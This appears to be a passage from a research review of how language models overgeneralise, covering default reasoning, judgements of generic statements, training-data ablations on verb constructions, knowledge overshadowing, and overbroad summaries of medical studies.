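A large gap means that the model handles supporting facts well but fails to withdraw the conclusion when it learns of an exception, like still saying that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety is a penguin. On chains of default rules, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.935 and answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of defeating facts. Some of these failures may be mild, since a model that changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no" would also be marked wrong. But in branching trees of invented kinds, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 percent of irrelevant facts. The chat models of 2023 had the opposite problem of changing their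 answers too easily.

GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, which only two of the set-ups used. Qwen3-32B gives the cleanest comparison because it can run with or without reasoning. Reasoning cut its gap on default rules from 0.670 to 0.008. This seems to contradict Kirkpatrick and Sterken, but they prompted ordinary chat models to write out steps, whereas Qwen3's developers trained it to reason before answering. The tasks also differ, and written steps ought to help a model keep track of a long chain of facts.

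Even with reasoning, GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.668 on default rules, though it had almost none when properties passed down a family tree. It correctly said 95.4 percent of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but then gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3 percent of the time. A model that recognises that a fact makes a conclusion less likely may therefore still fail to drop the conclusion. The size of the gap also depends on the question format. Qwen3's gap without reasoning rose from 0.670 to 0.816 when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking about the conclusion.

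When a model allows for an exception, its predictions still depend on how widely it applies that exception. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates this with a single penguin that contradicts "birds fly". Exempting only that penguin leads to a wrong prediction about the next one, while exempting all birds loses good predictions about robins. GPT-3.5 made the second kind of error when it inferred that Yebs were hornless.

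Cooper and colleagues ask models to repair sets of biological rules while a program checks which predictions change. Two of the six systems solved all 336 tasks, and none of the valid repairs to a challenged prediction damaged other predictions. But only 36 tasks called for an exception, and a model could pass those by exempting only the observed case. The researchers are developing a version in which the exception must also cover similar cases without affecting the rest.

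## What moves a model's judgement of a generic statement

People readily accept "lions have manes" but are lukewarm about "lions are male", although only male lions have manes. The inheritance tests examined what models infer from a generic, whereas Abassy and colleagues examined why models accept one. They found that several factors that affect people's judgements also affect models', but that the strongest factor is whether the model judges the statement to be true.

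Six of the twelve instruction-tuned models are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four are larger models that answered directly, including GPT-4.1, and two are the reasoning models Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models rated 84 sentences that people had already rated and 732 natural generics from ConGen that have no human ratings.

### A rule for human judgements

The human ratings come from *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint* (Ryu, Yang and Park, 2022). One group of participants rated how acceptable each sentence was, from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Another group rated prevalence or cue validity. For "ducks lay eggs", prevalence was how likely a duck is to lay eggs, rated from 0 to 100, and cue validity was how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, rated from −3 to +3.

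Twenty of the sentences place one kind inside another, as in "dogs are mammals", and their acceptability mostly follows prevalence. The other 64 describe a feature. For these, Ryu and colleagues fitted the following equation, where A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Because of the last term, cue validity and prevalence each have less effect as the other rises. An extra point of cue validity adds about 0.92 to acceptability when prevalence is 24, but only 0.26 when prevalence is 90.

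| | Mosquitoes carry malaria | Cars are yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (P) | 23.61 | 23.43 |
| Cue validity (C) | 2.26 | 0.54 |
| Constant | −1.81 | −1.81 |
| 0.04P | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| 1.16C | +2.62 | +0.63 |
| −0.01(P × C) | −0.53 | −0.13 |
| Predicted acceptability | 1.22 | −0.37 |
| People's average rating | 2.26 | −0.43 |

Carrying malaria is a strong clue that an insect is a mosquito, while being yellow says much less about whether something is a car. A rare property can therefore support a generic if it is distinctive enough. (The figure of 24 is what participants expected. Far fewer mosquitoes actually carry malaria. The same participants put egg-laying at 70 for ducks.)

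The rule fails badly on some well-known examples. "Ducks lay eggs" and "Canadians are right-handed" have similar prevalence ratings, at 70 and 72, and the rule predicts acceptability of 1.24 and 0.95. People rated them 2.76 and −0.87, so something other than prevalence and cue validity must separate the two sentences.

It is also uncertain how far the rule applies beyond these 84 sentences. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed 175 participants exact figures for how common a feature was in two invented groups of aliens. Average ratings of the generic rose from −1.31 when the feature was rare in the group to 1.40 when it was common. They rose only from −0.15 when the feature was less common than in the other group to 0.11 when it was more common, and the two factors did not interact significantly. But the groups never differed by more than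 20 percentage points, so the experiment had no case as lopsided as mosquitoes and malaria.

### How closely models follow the rule

On the 64 feature sentences, the correlation between the models' acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 for OLMo-3-7B to 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B. The newest models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, reached only 0.68 and 0.58, although their prevalence ratings were the closest to people's of any in the study.

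Higher prevalence and higher cue validity both generally raised acceptability, as they do for people. The evidence that the two factors interact is weaker. Abassy and colleagues estimated the interaction four ways in each of the twelve models, using either the models' own ratings of the two factors or ratings averaged across people or models. Of the 48 estimates, 43 were in the same direction as for people, but only 14 of those were statistically significant. Adding the interaction hardly improved predictions for held-out sentences, even for people, so the interaction is a poor test of whether a model judges generics as people do.

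Prevalence and cue validity together account for 55 percent of the variation in people's ratings of the feature sentences, but only 10 percent of the variation in Gemini-3.8-Flash's ratings and 12 percent in Qwen3.8-Flash's. These two factors may affect the newest models' ratings in the same direction as people's, but the models' ratings depend mostly on other factors.

For the six smaller models, p-acceptability (here, how predictable the property is once the kind has been named) correlated with people's ratings of all 84 sentences at 0.39 to 0.46. The models' written answers correlated more strongly, at 0.51 to 0.84. P-acceptability is harder to compare across these sentences than across "all", "most" and "some" in front of the same words, because properties such as "carry malaria" and "are yellow" differ in length and in how common their words are, and both differences affect the probabilities.

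### Characteristic and striking properties

One possible difference between the generics about ducks and Canadians is whether the property is characteristic of the kind. Abassy and colleagues asked each model whether a property is characteristic of a kind or merely common among its members. Nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians, and most of the larger ones rejected the generic "Canadians are right-handed".

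On the feature sentences, prevalence and cue validity explained 18 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1's judgements and 10 percent in Gemini-3.8-Flash's. Adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking each property is raised these figures to 44 and 36 percent. Almost all of the increase came from the ratings of how characteristic the property was. The increase was much smaller for the natural generics.

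A model could appear to make this distinction by rating any common property as characteristic. The researchers therefore compared minority characteristic generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", with generics about merely common properties, such as "cars have radios". People rate the common properties as slightly more prevalent. After the researchers adjusted for prevalence, seven of the twelve models still rated the minority characteristic generics as more characteristic. The two reasoning models had the largest gaps, at more than three points on the scale from −3 to +3.

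The human overgeneralisation effect depends on this distinction, since people accept universals like "all lions have manes" far more often than those like "all cars have radios". A model that treats manes and radios differently could make the same mistake, but Abassy and colleagues used sentences with "all" only to measure which quantifier made the property most probable, and did not ask the models to rate them.

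Older models seem to have been worse at distinguishing properties people see as part of being a certain kind of thing, such as an airplane's wings, from those that are just usual, such as its passengers. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, first presented in 2024, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) had people rate 208 generics with and without an added reason. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9 on a scale from −3 to +3, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. For airplanes having passengers, adding the reason lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6.

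Hu and colleagues took six pre-trained models, including BERT and GPT-2, and measured the similarity between each model's internal representations of a kind, such as airplanes, and a property, such as wings. Wings were closer to airplanes than passengers were, but such differences largely disappeared once they controlled for prevalence. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the sentences directly instead. After the same control, the difference was barely detectable in GPT-3.5 (p = 0.04) but clear in GPT-4 (p < 0.00001).

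Hu and colleagues take GPT-4's success as proof that language alone can teach the distinction, but the comparison with older models doesn't isolate the cause of that success. GPT-4 was larger and instruction-tuned, and it answered a question about "because", while the older models were scored on a measure of association. A fairer test would ask a model the same question before and after tuning.

Whether a property was striking had little effect in the newer experiment. All twelve models judged carrying malaria to be more alarming than having a radio, but this did not make them more likely to accept the generic, even when the property was rare. Five of the six smaller models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. Abassy and colleagues suggest that safety tuning may have made the smaller models less likely to endorse blunt statements about harm.

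It is not yet clear whether models differ from people in this respect. In the experiment with aliens, danger raised people's ratings only when about half the group had the feature, and then by 0.14 points. But *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* reports three experiments in which people endorsed generics about high-impact features more readily, especially when the features were rare.

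### Truth and overreach

To find factors that the psychological theories had missed, Abassy and colleagues compared the words the smaller models used to explain their ratings in 549 rejections and 834 acceptances. "Not", "all" and "incorrect" were the clearest signs of rejection, and "implies all" was also a sign. Acceptances more often contained words such as "correct" and "fact".

The researchers therefore also asked all twelve models how factually accurate the sentence is and whether it claims more than is warranted, which they call overreach. For example, the models agreed that most engineers are male, but rated "engineers are male" as both inaccurate and overreaching.

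Factual accuracy was the strongest of the six factors in every model on the natural generics, and in ten of the twelve models on the feature sentences with human ratings. Overreach mattered less. In GPT-4.1's ratings of natural feature generics, an increase of one standard deviation in factual accuracy was associated with an increase of 0.62 standard deviations in acceptability, and the same increase in overreach with a decrease of 0.10, holding the other factors constant. The corresponding figures were 0.35 and 0.13 for Qwen3.8-Flash, and 0.21 and almost zero for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

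Accuracy unsurprisingly predicts acceptability, because the two questions are nearly the same, although the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. But if a model accepts "ducks lay eggs" because it rates the sentence as accurate, we still need to explain why it gives that rating when drakes lay no eggs.

Abassy and colleagues propose that prevalence and the other psychological factors influence the judgement of truth, which then influences acceptance. Accuracy and overreach also explain almost everything those factors explain about the ratings of natural generics, which fits the proposal. This overlap is also consistent with a model answering all these questions from one general impression of the sentence. All six factors together explain just 10 percent of the variation in Gemini-3.8-Flash's ratings of natural feature generics and 20 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash,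 compared with 29 to 68 percent for the other ten models.

The wording of the acceptability question is another weakness, because "acceptable" sometimes seems to have meant "well formed". Almost every model accepted "tables are 10 feet long", including some that rated it as inaccurate, and some explanations cited correct grammar.

Overreach is the factor closest to overgeneralisation, but a model may give a high overreach rating for either of two reasons. It may rightly judge that "engineers are male" is too sweeping, or it may mistake a harmless generic for a claim about every member of the kind and reject it for "implying all". The ratings don't separate these cases. The study also doesn't count accepting "ducks lay eggs" as a mistake, so it gives no rate of overgeneralisation for any of its models.

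### Pushing the hidden states

Correlations between ratings can't show what a model uses to reach its judgement, so Abassy and colleagues intervened in the six smaller models. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers use to produce the answer. Abassy and colleagues adapted a method from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), in which El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues changed models' answers about which of two people was born first by shifting the hidden state along a direction associated with birth years.

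The first step was to record the hidden states while the model read questions about each factor for the natural feature generics. A regression then found how the hidden state changes as the rating of one factor rises and the other five stay fixed. That pattern of change is the factor's direction, v. Next, the model read the acceptability question, and the researchers added a multiple of v to its hidden state, h, at one layer:

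h′ = h + α × s × v/‖v‖

Here s is the typical distance of hidden states from their average, and α was −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Dividing by the length of v makes pushes along different directions equally large. The researchers measured the change in the expected rating, the average of the possible answers weighted by the probability the model gives each. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction.

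The table gives the change in acceptability per unit of push. For the random direction, it shows only the size of the change.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Cue validity | Strikingness | Overreach | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.72 | +0.30 | +0.22 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.88 | +1.65 | +0.48 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.07 | +1.81 | +0.51 | −0.88 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +2.50 | +1.44 | +0.39 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
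| Gemma-2-9B | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.36 | −0.64 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.22 | +1.00 | +0.43 | −0.57 | 0.07 |

Pushing along the overreach direction lowered acceptability in all six models, although in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the fall was less than twice the size of the random effect. This rules out one simple explanation of the other results. Most of the questions used the same scale from −3 to +3, so a direction might have encoded only "answer with a higher number", but in that case the push would have raised acceptability.

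A large push can also move a hidden state far outside its normal range. In a second test, the researchers took each sentence in the bottom quarter for a factor and replaced its position along that factor's direction with that of a random sentence from the top quarter, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. They also did the reverse, then subtracted the change in acceptability for sentences moved down from the change for sentences moved up.

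For factual accuracy, this difference was 1.79 points in Mistral-7B and between 0.41 and 1.37 in four other models. In Gemma-2-9B it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overreach lowered acceptability by 0.10 to 0.58 points in five models and had no effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Strikingness changed the ratings by at most 0.07, so its larger effects in the table probably come from pushing the models further than real sentences do.

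These interventions are stronger evidence than finding a factor in the hidden states, because information can be readable there without affecting what the model does (*Representation Without Control*, 2026). But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that changing behaviour by changing a hidden state does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. The directions may also overlap, so a push along cue validity could also shift the model's estimate of truth, even though the regression holds the other factors fixed.

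The factual accuracy direction may not carry over to other tasks either. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such directions change with the layer, task type and instructions. Applying the method to overgeneralisation would therefore mean fitting new directions on sentences with "all". Researchers could then take a model that accepts "all ducks lay eggs", shift its activations along the direction that marks a sentence as an overgeneralisation, and check whether it now rejects that sentence but still accepts true universals such as "all ducks are birds".

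## Training experiments that change the evidence a model sees

Shifting a hidden state can show what information a trained model uses, but researchers have to change the training data to find out how the model came to use it. Suppose a model gives a low probability to "one hour was lasted by the meeting". The reason may be that "last" almost never appears in the passive, or that the model has learned something about the verb's meaning that also explains why people avoid the passive. In ordinary text, verbs with such meanings are also rare in the passive, so testing the trained model on more verbs won't show which explanation is right.

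Researchers can test how one kind of evidence affects a model by training one copy on ordinary text and another on text in which they have changed only that evidence. If the two copies differ more than repeated runs on the same text do, the change in the data caused the difference. The clearest experiments of this kind concern grammar and made-up facts, where researchers can find or write the relevant sentences.

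### How a learner finds out that "Tom laughed me" is wrong

English-speaking children hear both "it broke" and "he broke it", and many other verbs work the same way. They also hear "I laughed", so they might expect "Tom laughed me" to mean that Tom made me laugh. Children do say things like this and later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar systematically.

English speakers can't be rejecting sentences just because they have never heard the verb used that way. Leong and Linzen (2024) give the example of "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*. Hardly anyone has heard "defenestrate" in the passive, but English speakers accept this sentence and reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting".

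Linguists have proposed two explanations of how learners work out that a verb can't be used in a particular construction. Under preemption, using a verb in one construction counts as evidence against using it in another that means nearly the same. Someone who says "she made me laugh" could have said "she laughed me" if English allowed it, so each such sentence is a hint that English doesn't. Under entrenchment, every ordinary use of the verb counts as evidence, including "he is laughing" and "she laughed at me".

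"She made me laugh" is evidence under both proposals, so the question is whether it has more influence than other uses of "laugh". This is hard to answer for people, because the two kinds of evidence overlap and nobody has a record of everything a person has heard. Experiments with invented languages get round the problem. Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues (2025) ran five, all of which supported preemption, while three found no effect of entrenchment, according to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*

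### Removing "made me laugh" from the training text

In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained small models from scratch, which let them control the evidence in a way that is impossible with children. The training data was the English part of CHILDES, about 26 million words of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 115 million parameters and were not instruction-tuned. The researchers reduced every word to its base form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" counted as evidence about the same verb.

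The researchers studied six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". CHILDES contains 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb, 99 of them in sentences like "she made me laugh". The researchers removed those 99 sentences from one version of the training text and 99 other uses of "laugh" from another. Both versions contain "laugh" equally often, so entrenchment predicts no difference between the models trained on them. Preemption predicts that models trained without sentences like "she made me laugh" will assign a higher probability to "Tom laughed me". The researchers trained five models on each version for each verb, or 60 in all.

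The test set had 100 pairs of sentences for each verb, such as "Tommy laugh Mary" and "Tommy make Mary laugh", none of which occur in CHILDES. Models trained on the full text generally gave the correct form, with "make", a higher probability for all six verbs. For verbs like "hit", the form without "make" was more likely, and verbs like "break", which allow both forms, fell in between. The models had therefore learned the restriction, but these results don't show which evidence in the text they learned it from.

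To answer this question, Wang and colleagues measured the model's average loss on the wrong sentences, which is their surprisal per word. A higher loss means that the model finds the wrong form less likely. They rejected measuring how strongly the model prefers the right form to the wrong one, because the experiment itself changes how often the model sees the right form. The losses in this table are invented.

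| Training text | Loss on "Tom laugh me" | Loss on "Tom make me laugh" | Preference for the right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made me laugh" kept | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "Made me laugh" removed | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

Here, removing the "made me laugh" sentences makes both forms less likely, the wrong one only slightly. The preference for the right form therefore weakens, which looks like evidence of preemption even though the wrong form has not become more likely. When the team applied the preference measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption.

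The loss on the wrong form generally showed the reverse. Models that had never seen "she made me laugh" assigned "Tom laughed me" a lower probability than models that had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat the two constructions as related, since "she boiled the water" and "she made the water boil" are both grammatical. A model that has learned this connection may assign a higher probability to "she laughed me" after seeing "she made me laugh".

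The team also removed all 7,452 sentences of the "made me laugh" type from the training data, whatever the verb. As preemption predicts, models trained without these sentences generally gave the wrong forms higher probability than models trained without an equal number of other verb uses. The effect was weak, but it suggests that examples from many verbs together make the error less likely, even though one verb's own examples do not.

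One explanation is that these models could no longer learn the connection between the two constructions. To test this, the team removed only the 4,675 such sentences whose verbs take no object and kept sentences like "she made the water boil". The effect was about as strong for most of the six verbs but reversed for "laugh". This result favours a real, if abstract, form of preemption, because the models could still learn the connection from verbs like "boil".

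Wang and colleagues also compared the losses on paired test sentences before and after each training step that included a sentence like "she made me laugh". The losses on the right and wrong forms tended to rise and fall together, whereas preemption would make the right form more likely and the wrong form less likely. This fits the idea that the models connect the constructions, but the paired sentences also share a verb and two nouns, so anything that made those words easier to predict would lower both losses.

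The results are less reliable for verbs with few sentences of the relevant type in CHILDES. "Sneeze" has only 31 and "smile" has 15, and for both verbs the effect changed direction when the team repeated the experiment without reducing words to their base forms. The failure of verb-specific preemption also does not establish entrenchment, because the experiment tested whether "she made me laugh" has special influence and did not measure how much ordinary uses of "laugh" discourage the error.

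### Evidence for preemption in larger models

Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, using 14 pre-trained models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared the surprisal of a verb's usual and unusual forms. For verbs such as "donate", which people use almost entirely in one construction, surprisal in Llama 2 7B was 2.41 bits per word higher for the unusual form. For verbs such as "give", which allow both, the difference was 0.33 bits. Across 80 verbs, the correlation between this difference and people's judgements was 0.79.

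The difference also depended much more on how dominant the usual form was than on how common the verb was overall. Guo and colleagues measured dominance as a share, which (apart from a small correction for rare verbs) is:

share = uses in the usual form / (uses in the usual form + uses in the unusual form)

This share is high whenever the unusual form is rare, so it can't show whether "donate the library a book" is unlikely because the model saw "donate a book to the library" or just because it hardly ever saw the wrong form.

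Guo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on altered text. Tripling the examples of the usual form of ten verbs strengthened the model's preference for that form by 0.73 bits, while tripling the examples of the unusual form weakened the preference by only 0.29 bits. They argue that this asymmetry shows that the usual form suppresses the unusual one. But extra examples of the usual form make it more likely whether or not the unusual form becomes less likely, so Wang and colleagues' objection to preference measures applies. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training doesn't reproduce how a model first learned the restriction.

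### Verbs that resist the passive

Leong and Linzen trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as an English speaker has encountered by adolescence. They measured each verb's passive drop, the gap between the scores of an active sentence and its passive version. Across 28 verbs, the models' drops closely matched people's (r = 0.91). In both cases, the drop was far larger for "last" and "cost" than for "push". The correlation was only 0.42 on an older, noisier set of judgements covering 475 verbs.

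The team then changed how often verbs appeared in the passive. In the original text, "drop" occurred 3,279 times in active sentences and 1,146 times in passive ones, while "last" occurred 723 times in active sentences and 4 in passive ones. The team deleted nearly all the passives of "drop", so that its ratio of active to passive matched that of "last", and trained new models. They did the same for 12 pairs of verbs. In every pair, the passive drop of the altered verb grew, but it usually stayed well below that of the verb whose ratio it now matched. Relative frequency therefore affects the restriction but does not fully explain it.

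This is weaker support for entrenchment than it seems. A model that sees fewer examples of "was dropped" will find the phrase less likely, whereas entrenchment claims that *active* sentences are evidence against the passive. Leong and Linzen came closer to testing that claim with an invented verb that appeared only in active sentences, up to 2,000 times. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became. However, the drop is again the difference between the active and passive scores. Sentences with the new verb scored higher the more often the models had seen it, so the gap may have grown because active sentences gained more than passive ones did.

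The experiments on meaning gave mixed results. Verbs tend to resist the passive when the event does not affect the object, as when a meeting lasts an hour. The team put "cost", "resemble" and "last" into active training sentences in place of verbs such as "drop", whose objects are affected. The models' acceptability scores then rose for passives of "cost" and "resemble", but did not reliably change for passives of "last".

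The invented verb gave the opposite result. Its passive drop was slightly larger when it had appeared in sentences about strongly affected things, such as a robbed shop (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen treat this as evidence that meaning plays a role, although their hypothesis predicts a smaller drop.

### Patterns that models fail to extend

A model may also avoid a wrong form because it is slow to extend the pattern. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested this by teaching people and pre-trained models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. They then checked whether the people and models put the right nouns in the right places in passive sentences.

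In the first experiment, the made-up verb "blork" described something white things do to red things, a pattern that fits no existing English verb. People were about as accurate with passive sentences as with active ones, but all the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, did worse with passives. The same happened when "blork" described something buildings do to vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter".

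In the last experiment, the made-up verb "blork" described something people did to drinks, so it could mean something like "sip". This was the first experiment in which any model did at least as well with passives as with actives. BERT and Llama 3.2 1B did, but GPT-2, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 2.8B still did worse with passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that models extend the pattern by analogy with familiar verbs, whereas people can rely on grammatical form alone.

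None of these models has more than about 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's largest ones. The analysis also left out people who had not learned the active pattern, so the human group was selective. Still, the experiment suggests another reason why Wang and colleagues' models avoided "Tom laughed me". If "laugh" is not similar enough to "break" and "boil", a model may never extend the pattern to it, even without evidence against the sentence.

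### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model may have read the correct answer to a factual question and still give a more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing and treat it as a kind of overgeneralisation. When they asked the pre-trained model OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The example is not ideal, because the model may have had no rarer association to overshadow. The team counted 431 mentions in the training data that paired the description with men and none that paired it with women.

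Controlled training gives better evidence. The team took several pre-trained models and trained them further on made-up facts, such as the year or place of an invented event. For each example of a rare kind of fact, the models saw between 10 and 100 examples of a common kind. The researchers then calculated a relative error rate:

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

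The division adjusts for how well the model learned the common facts. If the model gives the common answer to 90 percent of common questions and to 45 percent of rare ones, R is 50 percent. The table shows R, in percent, for two of the models.

| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of an event | Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Year of an event | Pythia 410M | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
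| Place of an event | Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Place of an event | Pythia 410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Random sequences | Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Random sequences | Pythia 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 |

The error rate rises with the imbalance in every row. It is also higher in the larger of these two models, but error rates do not always rise with model size. For random sequences at 100:1, Pythia 160M had a higher rate (95.8 percent) than Pythia 2.8B (92.7 percent).

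Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, next trained models from scratch on random sequences, so that nothing learned earlier could interfere. Many sequences shared most of their tokens and had the same ending, while a few shared those tokens but ended differently. This is a pattern with exceptions, like "birds can fly" and penguins, with all the meaning taken out. The ratio of common to rare cases, P, ran from 2:1 to 100:1, and the error rate followed a simple rule:

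R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate. The rule must break down eventually, since the error rate for random sequences had already reached 100 percent in the earlier experiments. The error rate rose in the same way with model size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rare case. The fitted rules also predicted error rates for models trained further on ordinary-language tasks, with an average relative error of 8 percent, which would be 4 percentage points if the true rate were 50 percent.

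Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors come from competition between facts as well as from rarity, so a model can get even a fairly common fact wrong when a more common one competes with it. Their method for choosing a model's next word supports this. For example, a model asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning might name Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The method compares the model's predictions with and without the word "African" and favours answers that the word makes more likely.

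Without further training of the models, the method raised accuracy on the team's own test from 20.8 to 46.8 percent for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and from 21.6 to 49.5 percent for Mistral 7B. The models must therefore have already contained some information about the right answers that their ordinary predictions did not reflect.

### Overshadowing that fades with training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models from scratch on similar sequences and measured the error rate after every pass through the data. The error rate climbed to nearly 100 percent, stayed there for a time and then fell. Early in training, the common sequences account for most of the loss, so the model mainly learns those. Once it has learned them, the exceptions make up more of the remaining loss, and the model begins to learn the exceptions too.

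Larger models began to make the errors sooner but also recovered sooner. The same model with the same ratio can therefore have a high or a low error rate depending on how long it trains, which qualifies the 2025 law. A higher ratio also led to a quicker recovery, partly because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, which left fewer exceptions to memorise.

The recovery depended on repetition, since every exception appeared again in each pass. It was slower when each pass contained more data, and so more exceptions to learn. A rare fact may appear only a few times in web text, so a model trained on that text may never reach the recovery stage.

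The evidence from full-sized models is only correlational. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the answers. References were more accurate on topics with more published work, a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data. Among 16 models from four families, topic frequency and model size together explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy.

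Smith and colleagues did not separate competition from rarity. Larger models were more accurate in their study. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding of faster recovery better than it fits a law in which errors keep rising with model size. Frequency still matters in newer models. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent improvements are concentrated in frequent facts and language patterns.

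### Whether grammar and facts share a mechanism

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, evidence about "she made me laugh" spreads to "she laughed me" because the model has learned that the constructions are related. Overshadowing occurs when a model answers a rare question with the common answer to a similarly worded one. Both would follow if models learn what similar contexts have in common before they learn what distinguishes them.

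Models probably learn exceptions differently from people, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. Each time a common word follows a set of words, training makes that word more likely there and leaves less probability for a rare one. "She made me laugh" competes less directly with "she laughed me", because it can make "made" more likely than "laughed" after "she" but gives the model no evidence about what should follow "laughed". Sentences such as "she laughed at me" do provide that evidence, so text prediction has a built-in version of entrenchment. This may partly explain why preemption is so hard to find for single verbs.

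Frequency also has opposite effects in preemption and overshadowing. Under preemption, seeing the common, correct phrase "made me laugh" should help a model avoid the error "Tom laughed me". In overshadowing, the common answer is the error. A model can also learn a rare fact directly from text that states it, whereas it has to infer from other sentences that "Tom laughed me" is wrong.

"All ducks lay eggs" is closer to the factual case, since some texts say that only female ducks lay eggs. If the two cases work the same way, a model should overgeneralise early in training and stop once it has seen the exception often enough. Testing this would require training models on texts that differ in how often they mention male ducks, which none of these studies did.

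## Overgeneralised findings in summaries of scientific studies

Many people ask chat models to summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports that six of ten chat models stated results more broadly than the abstracts they were summarising. Several of the models clearly did, but the study mostly measured changes of tense. Its best-known claim, that models are nearly five times as likely as people to overgeneralise, comes from misreading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

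### How a summary widens a claim

Suppose a trial tests a migraine drug on 200 adults. A summary could widen the result in three steps.

| Change | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Among 200 adults with chronic migraine, the drug reduced headache days over 12 weeks. |
| Drop the sample | The drug reduced headache days. |
| Change past tense to present | The drug reduces headache days. |
| Turn the finding into advice | People with migraine should take the drug. |

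Without a description of the sample, a reader can't tell that the participants were adults with chronic migraine, and may expect the drug to help children or people who get two migraines a year. The present tense turns a report of one trial into a claim about what the drug does in general. The advice goes furthest beyond the findings, because whether people should take a drug also depends on its side effects, its price and the alternatives, and the trial may not have covered any of these.

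A real summary can change a finding in several ways at once. One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that isn't in the conclusion Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the trial.

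### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals, and 100 full medical articles. Ten instruction-tuned models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles.

Two researchers then labelled each text as "generalised" if any of its claims about results was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

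The table shows the percentage of summaries of the medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. A second prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Twenty percent of the original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy prompt |
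|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
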